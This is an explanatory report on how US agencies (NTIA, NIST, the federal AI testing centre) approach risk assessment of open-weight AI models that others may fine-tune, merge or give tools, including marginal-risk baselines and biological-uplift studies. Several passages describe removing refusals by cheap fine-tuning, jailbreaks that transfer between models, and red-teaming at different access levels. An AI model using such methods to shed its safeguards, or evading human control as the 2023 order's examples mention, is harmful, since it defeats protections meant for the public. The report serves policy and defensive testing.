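# United States guidance on assessing open-weight AI models that others may modify

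## Open weights, later modification and the bodies that issue US guidance

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Some companies, including Meta, Mistral and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Z.ai, have published the weights of some of their models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Publishing the weights lets universities, small firms and hobbyists adapt a model they could not have afforded to train. It also lets people adapt the model for harm, and the initial developer (the organisation that trained it) cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

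Open-weight models are hard to assess because a test before release covers only the model as it is then, while much of the risk comes from how other people may later modify it. An assessor therefore has to decide how much further training to assume, which tools to expect people to add, and what to compare the resulting risk with. Since 2023, federal agencies, state legislatures and companies in the United States have had to deal with these questions, and their documents differ considerably in what they require and of whom.

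### What a holder of the weights can do

Several kinds of modification change the weights themselves. One is fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. *AI Model Weights*, a background chapter in a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of training on text in a language that the original data lacked. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to widen. A few months earlier, the agency's Federal Register notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), had cited a medical case in which researchers used low-rank adaptation to adapt an existing model to judge depth in endoscopic surgery. Low-rank adaptation is an inexpensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and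 leaves the originals unchanged.

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, which are measures meant to stop misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. A downstream modifier (anyone other than the initial developer who changes the model or builds it into a larger system) can train the model to stop refusing. A poison-control service, for example, might do this so that the model will discuss lethal doses. Filters are even easier to remove because they are usually separate programs, and someone running the weights on their own computer can leave them out.

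Merging combines the weights of two or more models. A legal advice line in Lisbon, for example, might merge a model tuned on Portuguese with one tuned on tenancy law. Compression makes a model smaller by storing each weight with less precision (quantization) or deleting some of the weights (pruning). Either method can help a translation app run on a phone without a signal.

NTIA's chapter stops there, with changes to the weights. A modifier can also leave the weights alone and build around them:

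- Tool integration connects the model to software it can operate, such as a calculator for a bookkeeping assistant.
- A scaffold is a program around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, so that it can write a spreadsheet formula, read the error message and try again.
- A text model can gain another type of input if someone attaches a network that translates pictures into a form it can process (usually with some extra training), after which it might read out handwritten recipes.
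- Spending more computing at run time means letting the model work longer or more often on one problem, for example by having it answer a maths puzzle fifty times and keeping the most common answer.

The effects of these changes add up. Someone can fine-tune a model to use a particular tool, put it in a scaffold built for that tool and then give it a hundred attempts. A test of the bare model, with one attempt per question, would be weak evidence of how that combination performs.

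### Why release is final

Deleting model weights from a website does not remove the copies people have already downloaded, and they can share those copies with others. NTIA noted that the French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which downloaders exchange pieces of a file and no single party controls distribution. Licences can forbid certain uses, but they are hard to enforce against people the developer cannot identify.

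The developer also cannot see what people do with the model, because anyone with the weights can run them on their own machine or on rented servers without going through the developer's systems. Hospitals and banks value this privacy because it lets them keep confidential data in-house, but it also hides the activity of someone planning a crime. This is slightly less of a problem with large models. NTIA observed that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request has some chance of working. Compression reduces that advantage because a smaller version needs less hardware.

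A closed model's weights stay on the company's servers, and customers use the model through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets software send inputs and receive outputs. The company can monitor and filter requests, suspend an account or withdraw the model. These controls are imperfect. People "jailbreak" closed models with cleverly worded prompts, and some companies sell fine-tuning over the API, which customers have used to weaken refusals. But a company that discovers such abuse can act on it quickly, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may never learn of it.

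A developer can also choose an intermediate arrangement, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or releasing a model in stages and watching for trouble before widening access. Both leave the developer some room to change course unless the weights leak.

### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Almost any useful technology can help someone do harm, so assessors usually ask how much risk a model adds to what already exists. This added risk is called marginal risk, and the choice of baseline, which is what they compare the model with, can decide the result of the assessment.

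In a hypothetical test, 100 volunteers attempt a hard laboratory-planning exercise that stands in for a dangerous one. Ten succeed with web search alone, 28 with an open-weight model that has been on the internet for a year, and 30 with the new model. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with a model over what they can do without it. With web search as the baseline, the uplift is 20 percentage points, which looks like a reason to hold the release. But the new model adds only 2 points over the older open-weight model, which looks negligible.

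If testers modify a new model before comparing it with an older one, a fair comparison requires modifying the older model in the same way. Suppose the testers fine-tune the new model first and 45 volunteers now succeed. That is 17 points more than with the older model as its developer released it. But an attacker could fine-tune the older model too, and if 43 volunteers succeed with that version, the gap is back to 2 points.

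NTIA adopted marginal risk as its framework, using closed models, other technologies and already released weights as baselines. Public commenters, including Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla, generally agreed with this approach. The argument for it is that without such a comparison, officials could restrict open models more harshly than equally dangerous alternatives. But each release can raise the baseline for the next. In the example above, ten successive releases that each add 2 points would raise the success rate by 20 points, though no single release would look alarming. NTIA recognised a version of this problem, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

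### The federal definition of 2023 and its revocation

The federal government's vocabulary for these models comes from the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Under it, a "dual-use foundation model" is an AI model that

- learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (roughly, by predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels);
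- is large, with tens of billions of parameters or more;
- can serve many different purposes; and
- "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception.

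Two parts of the definition matter most for open weights. The phrase "could be easily modified to exhibit" covers a model that cannot do anything dangerous today if a modest amount of work would make it able to. The definition's last sentence covers a model "even if" users receive it with technical safeguards against the dangerous uses. A model's refusal to help with a weapon therefore does not show that it falls outside the definition, because it might be able to help once someone removes the safeguards.

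The drafters did not define "easily" or specify a budget, skill level or amount of time, so whether a $200 or a $2 million fine-tuning run counts as easy modification depends on the reader. The size requirement, a minimum number of parameters, could also exclude a small specialised model that becomes dangerous after fine-tuning.

Three instructions in the order used this definition. The Commerce Department was to make companies report on their training of such models, including the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. The interim threshold for reporting was 10^26 training operations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidelines for testing such models and managing their risks. NTIA was to consult the public on models with widely available weights and then report to the President. The first risk listed for that consultation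 was people fine-tuning the models or removing their safeguards. NIST and NTIA each had 270 days, until 26 July 2024.

On 20 January 2025, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked the order, along with 77 other orders and memoranda. Three days later, the administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind, "as appropriate", any action that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. The revocation ended the old order's instructions, including the one to collect company reports, but did not automatically cancel documents that agencies had already produced. The NTIA report and the NIST drafts remained advice and voluntary guidance, though the presidential order that had called for them and given their central term its official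 standing was no longer in force.

Parts of Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, resemble parts of the 2023 order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The new order expands voluntary national security oversight of advanced models but does not require licensing or approval before release.

### Who issues the guidance, and whom it binds

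NTIA is the Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. It does not license or test AI models. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) draws on 332 public comments and two public events. As a report to the President, it can recommend that the government monitor or restrict models, but it cannot oblige developers to do anything.

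NIST, also part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its AI guidelines are voluntary, and it cannot fine developers for ignoring them. They are legally binding only where a contract or law requires their use.

A state statute binds the companies it covers, and the state can take them to court. It is also more durable than an executive order, which the next president can revoke. If a governor vetoes a bill and the legislature does not override the veto, the bill binds nobody, even if its wording proves influential.

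The federal government tests AI models through a small centre inside NIST that has had three names. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the centre would remain within NIST and be industry's main point of contact in government for testing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), so the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that the order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the new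 term covers exactly what the old one did.

The centre's work with companies relies on voluntary agreements, as it has under all of its names. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign rivals' systems. Open weights make this easier because the centre can download a Chinese model and test it without asking the developer.

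The centre's independence and permanence remain unsettled. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to transfer three of its senior officials there. By November, the centre had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). However, NIST lists a draft from the centre on how to measure uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

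### Timeline

- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- July 2024: NTIA publishes its report on open weights, and NIST the first draft of its guidelines on misuse risk (NIST AI 800-1).
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models.
- January 2025: NIST publishes a second draft of its guidelines. Days later President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
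- August 2025: OpenAI releases its gpt-oss open-weight models, having first fine-tuned one for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it could become.
- September 2025: CAISI publishes an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, and Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower successor to the bill he had vetoed.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- April 2026: CAISI evaluates DeepSeek V4 Pro.
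- June to August 2026: Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 and then GLM-5.3, the next open-weight models that the centre assesses.

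## The NTIA report of July 2024

NTIA published its report on open-weight models on 30 July 2024, nine months after Executive Order 14110 called for one. Its staff relied on existing research and the 332 public comments rather than their own tests.

NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. It advised the government not to restrict them for the time being, but to monitor the risks and prepare to act. It declined to judge whether open models did more harm than good overall, because they were changing too quickly to extrapolate from the current ones.

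### Three conditions for a marginal risk

The President had asked about open weights in particular, so NTIA tried to separate the risks that openness adds from the risks of AI in general. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- The risk is greater than that from non-AI technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the federal definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
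- The risk comes from future open releases and goes beyond that from open models already out.

Benefits had to meet the same conditions. One condition was to consider future releases, because a release cannot be undone and a restriction therefore works best on models that are not yet out. NTIA added that this condition matters most when officials are considering restricting weights, and less for a policy such as funding research.

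Heron is an invented model with 40 billion parameters, and its developer is about to publish the weights. Testers ask groups of 100 amateurs to break into a practice server within a day, as a stand-in for a real cyberattack. Each group gets different help.

| Help available | Successes out of 100 | Heron's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Heron with open weights, after testers have trained away its refusals | 34 | – |
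| Heron behind its developer's API, with safeguards working | 12 | 22 |
| Search engines and free security tools | 9 | 25 |
| The best model under 10 billion parameters, refusals trained away | 15 | 19 |
| The best large open model already released, refusals trained away | 31 | 3 |

Heron easily passes the comparisons with closed weights, with ordinary technology and with small models. It leads the open model already released by 3 points, but with groups of 100, chance could easily produce a gap that size. NTIA wanted officials to consider whether future models would bring "substantially greater" marginal risks than existing ones, but it gave no figure for "substantially". On most readings, 3 points would not be enough to justify restricting Heron.

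The result also depends on choices that NTIA left open. NTIA's wording is unclear about whether "closed" means Heron itself behind an API or the best closed model from a rival company. If people can jailbreak the rival's model and 30 of 100 then succeed, Heron's lead over closed models drops from 22 points to 4. NTIA also did not say whether testers should remove refusals from the comparison models as well as from the new one, as the testers in this example do.

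The comparison with small models also makes Heron's apparent marginal risk depend on which small models are available. If someone published an 8-billion-parameter model with which 33 amateurs succeeded, Heron's lead over small models would fall to 1 point. Heron would no longer appear to add marginal risk, although it would be just as useful to an attacker as before. This could easily happen. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

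The clearest marginal harm NTIA found came from small models. NTIA judged that open models had increased the risk of AI-generated sexual images of children and of non-consensual intimate images, compared with both closed models and older technology. One of the models behind this increase, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, a small fraction of the minimum in the federal definition. NTIA discussed the harm anyway, but a policy limited to models that meet the definition would not have addressed it.

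### The rising baseline

The baseline in NTIA's comparison with released models rises as better models come out. Once Heron is released, its successor has to beat 34 successes instead of 31. If eight more models follow, each 3 points better than the last, 58 of 100 amateurs will succeed with the final one, and the lead over search engines and free security tools will have grown from 25 points to 49. The comparison with non-AI technology would show that growth, but this would not be enough to justify a restriction, because a risk has to meet all three conditions.

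Letting the baseline move makes sense when working out what one restriction would achieve. If 31 amateurs already succeed with a free model, keeping Heron off the internet protects only against the other 3, while its legitimate users bear the full burden. But a moving baseline is the wrong way to decide how much danger to accept from a series of releases, because each decision takes the result of the previous one as given.

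NTIA recognized part of the problem. It cautioned that existing unsafe systems do not excuse another, and said that the risks of both open and closed models need managing. But it set no limit or procedure for applying this caution, so an official who agrees with it still cannot tell which of the nine models to object to.

As a remedy, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests first deciding how much risk is tolerable, then keeping that threshold stable and comparing marginal risk with it. With a ceiling of 40 successes, Heron could be released at 34 and its successor at 37, but the next model would reach the limit, even though it too adds only 3 points. However, if a developer abroad publishes a model that scores 45, keeping American models below 40 no longer prevents much harm. NTIA raised the same problem with restrictions in general, noting that the risks would persist if other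 countries able to build such models kept publishing them.

A comparison made on release day also goes out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which advises developers on open releases, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose strong reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still jailbreak it. Later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further. The framework supports comparing open models with existing tools and closed models, but finds that most evaluations still do not do this systematically. The test NTIA proposed is therefore stricter than common practice, though it is rather lenient.

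### Fine-tuning and tools

NTIA assumed that people would fine-tune open models, some of them for harmful purposes. It cited *BadLlama*, a 2023 experiment in which Gade and colleagues trained away the safety features of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 without spoiling its performance. At that price, an assessor has little reason to count an open model's refusals as protection against a determined user.

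Companies that sell fine-tuning of closed models can protect them by screening the customer's data or mixing in examples that reinforce safe behaviour. NTIA noted that these measures do not work reliably once the weights are public. It thought that weakening a model's dangerous knowledge before release might help, but added that researchers still had a limited understanding of how well different safeguards work.

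Removing refusals exposes what a model can already do, but training on specialised data can teach it something new. NTIA considered this possibility for chemical, biological and cyber tasks. In its comment, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the example of Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, a class that infects humans. The center argued that even if a developer leaves a dangerous ability out of an open model, others may be able to add it. Evo has about 7 billion parameters, so it too falls below the size in the federal definition.

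For cyberattacks, NTIA thought fine-tuning would most help groups that attack often enough to have their own training data and practice environments. It also mentioned a very different attacker, a hobbyist with $200. NTIA established that testers should expect fine-tuning, but it did not say which attacker to plan for, how much money, data and skill to assume, or how much fine-tuning to do in their tests.

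Open weights can also make closed models less safe. NTIA cited a jailbreak that researchers found on Llama 2 and that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. Some of the risk from closed models exists only because attackers can practise on open ones, which makes the risks of the two harder to compare.

NTIA was equally clear that fine-tuning has benefits. For instance, a company building a therapy chatbot can add filters for harmful mental health content that the developer of a general-purpose model would not have thought of.

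The report says very little about tools. NTIA listed "the ability of AI agents to manipulate the external environment" as something the government might track. In an endnote about loss of human control, it added that people who hold the weights can run a model with more permissions than its developer intended. The same endnote describes agents as unable to carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own, and NTIA declined to discuss the subject further because the work was at such an early stage.

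That was a fair description of agents in mid-2024, but someone following NTIA's report could test a model without tools, find little to worry about and stop there. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says developers should re-test the affected parts whenever a model's tool use or agent capabilities change materially. This is hard to apply to open weights because the developer may not know who is adding the tools.

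### Evidence that arrives after release

NTIA admitted that its approach has a timing problem. Most research on what open-weight models can do uses models that have already been released. This research can supply a baseline, but it cannot measure the effect of releasing a model that only its developer has seen. Evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might therefore appear only after its release, when a restriction would have little effect. NTIA expected this problem to continue unless research and monitoring improved.

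NTIA's way around the problem was to monitor closed models. Open models tend to match the abilities of the leading closed ones after some months or years, so the best closed models give early warning of what people will later be able to download. NTIA called the interval the "policymaking runway". Commenters disagreed about its length in 2024. Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year and the Center for AI Policy about a year and a half, while Meta said nobody could give a general estimate. Federal evaluators have since made their own estimates for particular models.

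Testing a closed model gives early warning about later open models only if evaluators test it without safeguards. Customers use a closed model with its refusals and filters in place, but attackers will use the later open equivalent without them. A test of the customer version would therefore underestimate what attackers could do with the open model. NTIA recommended that government testers and independent researchers get access to closed models, but it did not say that they should get versions without safeguards.

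The method also works only while closed models are ahead of open ones. If an open model overtakes the closed ones, there is no lead time, and the evidence has to come from testing that model before its release. NTIA wanted the government to track the gap between open and closed models partly so that it could anticipate this.

### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

NTIA considered three broad policies. The government could restrict open weights through bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release. That might keep some dangerous models from some people who would misuse them, but it would also hamper safety research and could push investment and talent abroad. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech. At the other extreme, the government could accept or promote openness, perhaps with subsidies. This would burden developers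 least, but it would limit the government's ability to understand and respond to the risks.

The policy NTIA chose was to monitor and keep restrictions in reserve. It acknowledged that monitoring costs money and can force companies into intrusive disclosures. It also conceded that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, so much of what it recommended was building that capacity. The work would run in a repeating cycle:

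1. Collect evidence. The government should standardise tests and audits and, where it has the authority, compel them, especially for closed models more capable than the best open ones. It should set criteria for which models need testing before their weights go public. It should also keep a portfolio of risks, each with indicators to watch, thresholds for concern and a set of possible responses.
2. Evaluate it. Officials should compare the indicators with the thresholds and measure the runway. They should also look beyond a model's size, to its training data, tested capabilities and number of users, among other things. For this they would need lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers.
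3. Act on it. The government could restrict access to a class of models, or intervene somewhere else, for example by controlling dangerous materials or improving the filters that catch phishing emails.

The report's discussion of testing models before release is the part most relevant to later modification. NTIA wanted evaluators to keep "the complete spectrum of model uses in mind", but its examples were deployment by the developer, distribution on hosting platforms and specific business uses. They did not include a copy fine-tuned by an attacker, although the report's chapter on risks described such copies at length.

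Under the report, officials should consider intervening once a risk crosses its threshold, "such that the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". The final decision therefore also depends on the three conditions and the moving baseline.

### The worked example in the appendix

NTIA's *Appendix* contains a template that shows how the cycle might run for one risk: that AI lets more people make a weapon, so that a malicious person within the country eventually does. Evaluators would watch two indicators. One is how much training a person needs in order to make the weapon with the model's help, and the other is how hard the materials are to get. They would start by red-teaming the most advanced open and closed models, and subject experts would judge how much the models helped. The two answers lead to a cell in a grid, and the numbers in the cell stand for possible responses:

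- 0: do nothing.
- 1: restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model.
- 2: restrict access to specific materials.
- 3: put security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models through an API with certain data, such as biological or chemical data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
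| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In NTIA's example, a person with a specialised master's degree can make a weapon with the help of a language model and materials from a supplier that faces no legal restrictions. In that case, according to NTIA, the government should consider restricting either the relevant class of models or the materials. NTIA stressed that the grid illustrates a way of deciding and does not propose thresholds.

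Even as an illustration, the grid handles the rising baseline better than the main text does, because its indicators describe what a person can do with a model's help, without reference to the previous model. If each release in a series slightly lowers the training needed, the result still moves from the doctorate column to the master's column and on towards the average person. NTIA did not present the grid as an answer to this problem, and its general rule for intervening still refers to marginal risk. But an agency that wanted a fixed ceiling could build one from the grid.

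The grid is weaker on modification because it does not specify whether evaluators should judge the model as released or after someone has fine-tuned it, and the answer can change the outcome. If the materials come from an unrestricted specialist supplier and the released model helps only people with doctorates, the grid's suggested response is to restrict the materials. If a fine-tuned copy would also help people with master's degrees, restricting the weights becomes an option. The only response in the grid that mentions fine-tuning applies to closed models, where a company runs the service and can check the data, but open weights have no such company to regulate.

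### Reactions and follow-through

Supporters liked that NTIA favoured openness for now, with monitoring to follow. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) included a statement praising NTIA for recognising the importance of open systems and calling for more active monitoring of the largest models. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models* also read the report favourably and called NTIA's condition for intervening "a relatively high standard".

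The sharper disagreements are in the comments NTIA received before the report. The software company Databricks wanted the government to allow open weights even for the most advanced models, because it thought the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks. Commenter Anthony Barrett wanted developers to try a restricted release first and publish the weights only if no substantial harm had emerged over a sufficient period. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security considered the biological risks grave enough for the government to have controls ready, though it did not ask for export controls on the models of the day. Databricks got the immediate outcome it wanted, while NTIA agreed with Johns Hopkins that controls might become necessary but did not have any ready to use.

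Progress since the report has been uneven. The government tests released models through the centre inside NIST, but this owes little to NTIA, whose report described the centre's testing of leading models as already planned. The centre has since stopped publishing its research. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 weakened compulsory disclosure at federal level, and the order of June 2026 expanded only voluntary oversight. It is unclear whether any agency keeps the portfolio of indicators and thresholds that NTIA proposed.

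In 2026, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models in a way that resembled the staged release NTIA had discussed. At the government's request, it began with a preview limited to a small group of trusted partners. But these are closed models, the arrangement was voluntary, and the request may have had nothing to do with NTIA's report.

### Biological uplift since 2024

In 2024, NTIA stated flatly that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with information on the internet. The claim was strong for the evidence behind it, since its endnote cites no supporting study and gives only a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold. Elsewhere, NTIA acknowledged that previous evaluations might not cover all the available models. The statement describes the models of mid-2024 and,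 given later evidence, is no longer a reliable guide to current ones.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

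AI made no significant difference to the main measure, completion of the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). There were signs of a smaller effect. In growing cells, the task where AI seemed to help most, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62.

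So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does little to show that the models gave no help.

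The trial also covers only part of what NTIA's conditions require. Its baseline was the internet, so it bears on the comparison with non-AI technology. It did not compare open models with closed ones, or new open models with old ones, and no one fine-tuned the models for the work. Hong and colleagues warned against using the results to estimate the worst case or the effect of building extra scaffolding and tools around a model, which are the cases that matter most for open weights.

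*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, found a much larger effect for work done on a computer. Novices tackled biology problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the tools. Together, the two studies suggest that AI already helps a great deal with the knowledge side of such work, while its effect on work at the bench is smaller and much less certain.

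Developers have become more worried. OpenAI's "High" level for biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in OpenAI's new family the same way, including the smallest and cheapest. These are decisions about which safeguards to switch on, so they do not prove that novices would succeed, but they reflect much more concern than a finding of "no uplift" would.

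Anthropic uses two thresholds, a lower one for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In 2026, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as reaching the lower threshold but not the higher, and said the judgement about the higher threshold was much less clear than for earlier models. It also applied the lower threshold to Claude Opus 5. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

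Outside reviewers have questioned how firm such judgements are. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examined the successor model Mythos 5.1, most of Anthropic's case for staying below the higher threshold rests on exercises in which people worked with the model and found its judgement, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. That finding depends heavily on how well those people used the model, and the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often did worse than the models did alone.

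All of these models are closed, so they are the kind of early warning that NTIA wanted the government to watch. The most relevant finding for open weights is Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If an open model becomes as capable, attackers will be able to remove its safeguards themselves.

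## NIST's draft guidelines: testing a model as an attacker might adapt it

NTIA expected attackers to fine-tune open-weight models but didn't tell testers how to imitate them. NIST's guidelines on misuse risk, NIST AI 800-1, come much closer to a test procedure. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, published the second public draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025. More than 70 experts had commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The institute then added three appendices, on ways to measure misuse risk, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyberattacks, and revised the text to make it more useful to developers of open models.

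The institute set seven objectives for developers: to identify how people might misuse a model, plan for that misuse, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before deployment, monitor and respond to misuse afterwards, and disclose how they manage all this. Testing falls under the fourth objective, measuring risk, whose two practices cover what a model can do (Practice 4.1) and whether attackers can get past its safeguards (Practice 4.2).

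### What the model can do at its best

Under Practice 4.1, developers base their tests on the harms they have already identified. For example, if a developer is worried that a criminal gang could use the model to find flaws in software, it tests whether the model can find flaws in sample code. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants developers to test during training, after training and once the model is part of a larger system.

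The institute suggests starting with cheap, automated tests. If a model fails simple questions related to a dangerous task, it probably cannot do the task itself, and the developer can stop testing. If the results are unclear or worrying, the developer moves on to more expensive and precise tests. These also help identify false alarms, because a model that looks dangerous on a cheap benchmark may be much less capable under realistic conditions.

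But a low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. Under Practice 4.1, testers should therefore "maximize model performance" by adjusting the prompts, the scaffold or, through fine-tuning, the weights themselves, or by "other means". Researchers call this work elicitation. For example, a model given 300 lines of faulty code might offer only general tips on secure programming, but find the bug when prompted to go through the code one function at a time. A scaffold could then let it run the code to confirm the bug, and fine-tuning on a few hundred worked examples could make it more reliable.

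This settles a question that NTIA left open. Developers should test an adapted copy as well as the model they plan to release.

Elicitation is hard to combine with quick tests. A developer could run the quick tests on the unmodified model, get a low score and stop without trying a fine-tuned copy. Practice 4.1 seems to rule this out, since its instruction to maximise performance applies to evaluation tasks in general. But the institute does not say so explicitly, and a quick test would lose its advantage if it needed weeks of elicitation first.

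Under Practice 4.1, developers should also consult relevant experts when designing tests and keep test questions out of the training data, since a model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is. They should also compare test results with the real-world record of proxy models, which are deployed models similar to the one under test. For example, a new model's score of 40% is easier to interpret if security researchers found a proxy model with the same score useful for real work.

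### The gap between testers and attackers

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that when attackers could put more effort or resources into adapting a model than the testers did, developers should "account for that gap" in interpreting the results. For example, two engineers might have three weeks to adapt a model before its release, while a well-funded criminal group could put ten people on it for six months.

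A large company's testers have more skill and computing power than a lone amateur, so their best score may also overstate what the amateur could do alone. But with open weights, one skilled person can publish a fine-tuned copy or a good scaffold that thousands of others can download. It therefore makes more sense to compare the testers' effort with the best effort that anyone is likely to share than with a typical attacker's.

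The appendix on chemical and biological misuse describes three example attackers besides governments: an organised violent group with some funding and perhaps access to facilities, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. Developers can assess each attacker's ability to build tools for a model, fine-tune it on private data and get round its safeguards. For cyberattacks, the institute suggests grouping attackers by motivation and sophistication, for example into criminals who use off-the-shelf software and state hackers who write their own.

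The institute doesn't give a budget or a number of working days for any of these profiles, or a formula for adjusting for the gap. A developer could add a margin to the score, set a stricter pass mark, or do more elicitation to see whether the score keeps rising. If it does, the testers have probably not found the model's limit.

### Safeguards and levels of access

Under Practice 4.2, the developer gives a red team a clear goal, such as getting a model's help with a harmful task or a safer stand-in for one. The stand-in must be at least as easy as the real task, so that if the team fails at it, they would probably fail at the real one too.

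The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends several ways to make the test realistic:

- Choose people with the right expertise who are independent of the developer, and give them incentives to succeed.
- Compare their skills, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. If the team has less, compensate with extra access to the model or by splitting a complex task into parts.
- Tell the team at least as much about the model as an attacker would know.
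- Remove legal obstacles, for example by waiving terms of service that forbid attacks on the model.

The red team should also consider each level of access an attacker might have, from limited use through an API to direct access to the model's code and weights, to find the lowest level at which the team succeeds. Suppose a team fails to misuse a model through an ordinary API account or a fine-tuning service that screens customers' data, but succeeds with the weights. The developer then has direct evidence that publishing the weights would add risk that selling access would not. NTIA's first condition for a marginal risk calls for this comparison.

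If the developer has already decided to publish the weights, it can learn much about attackers who download them only by testing with the highest level of access. A failed attack through the API is relevant only to the developer's own service.

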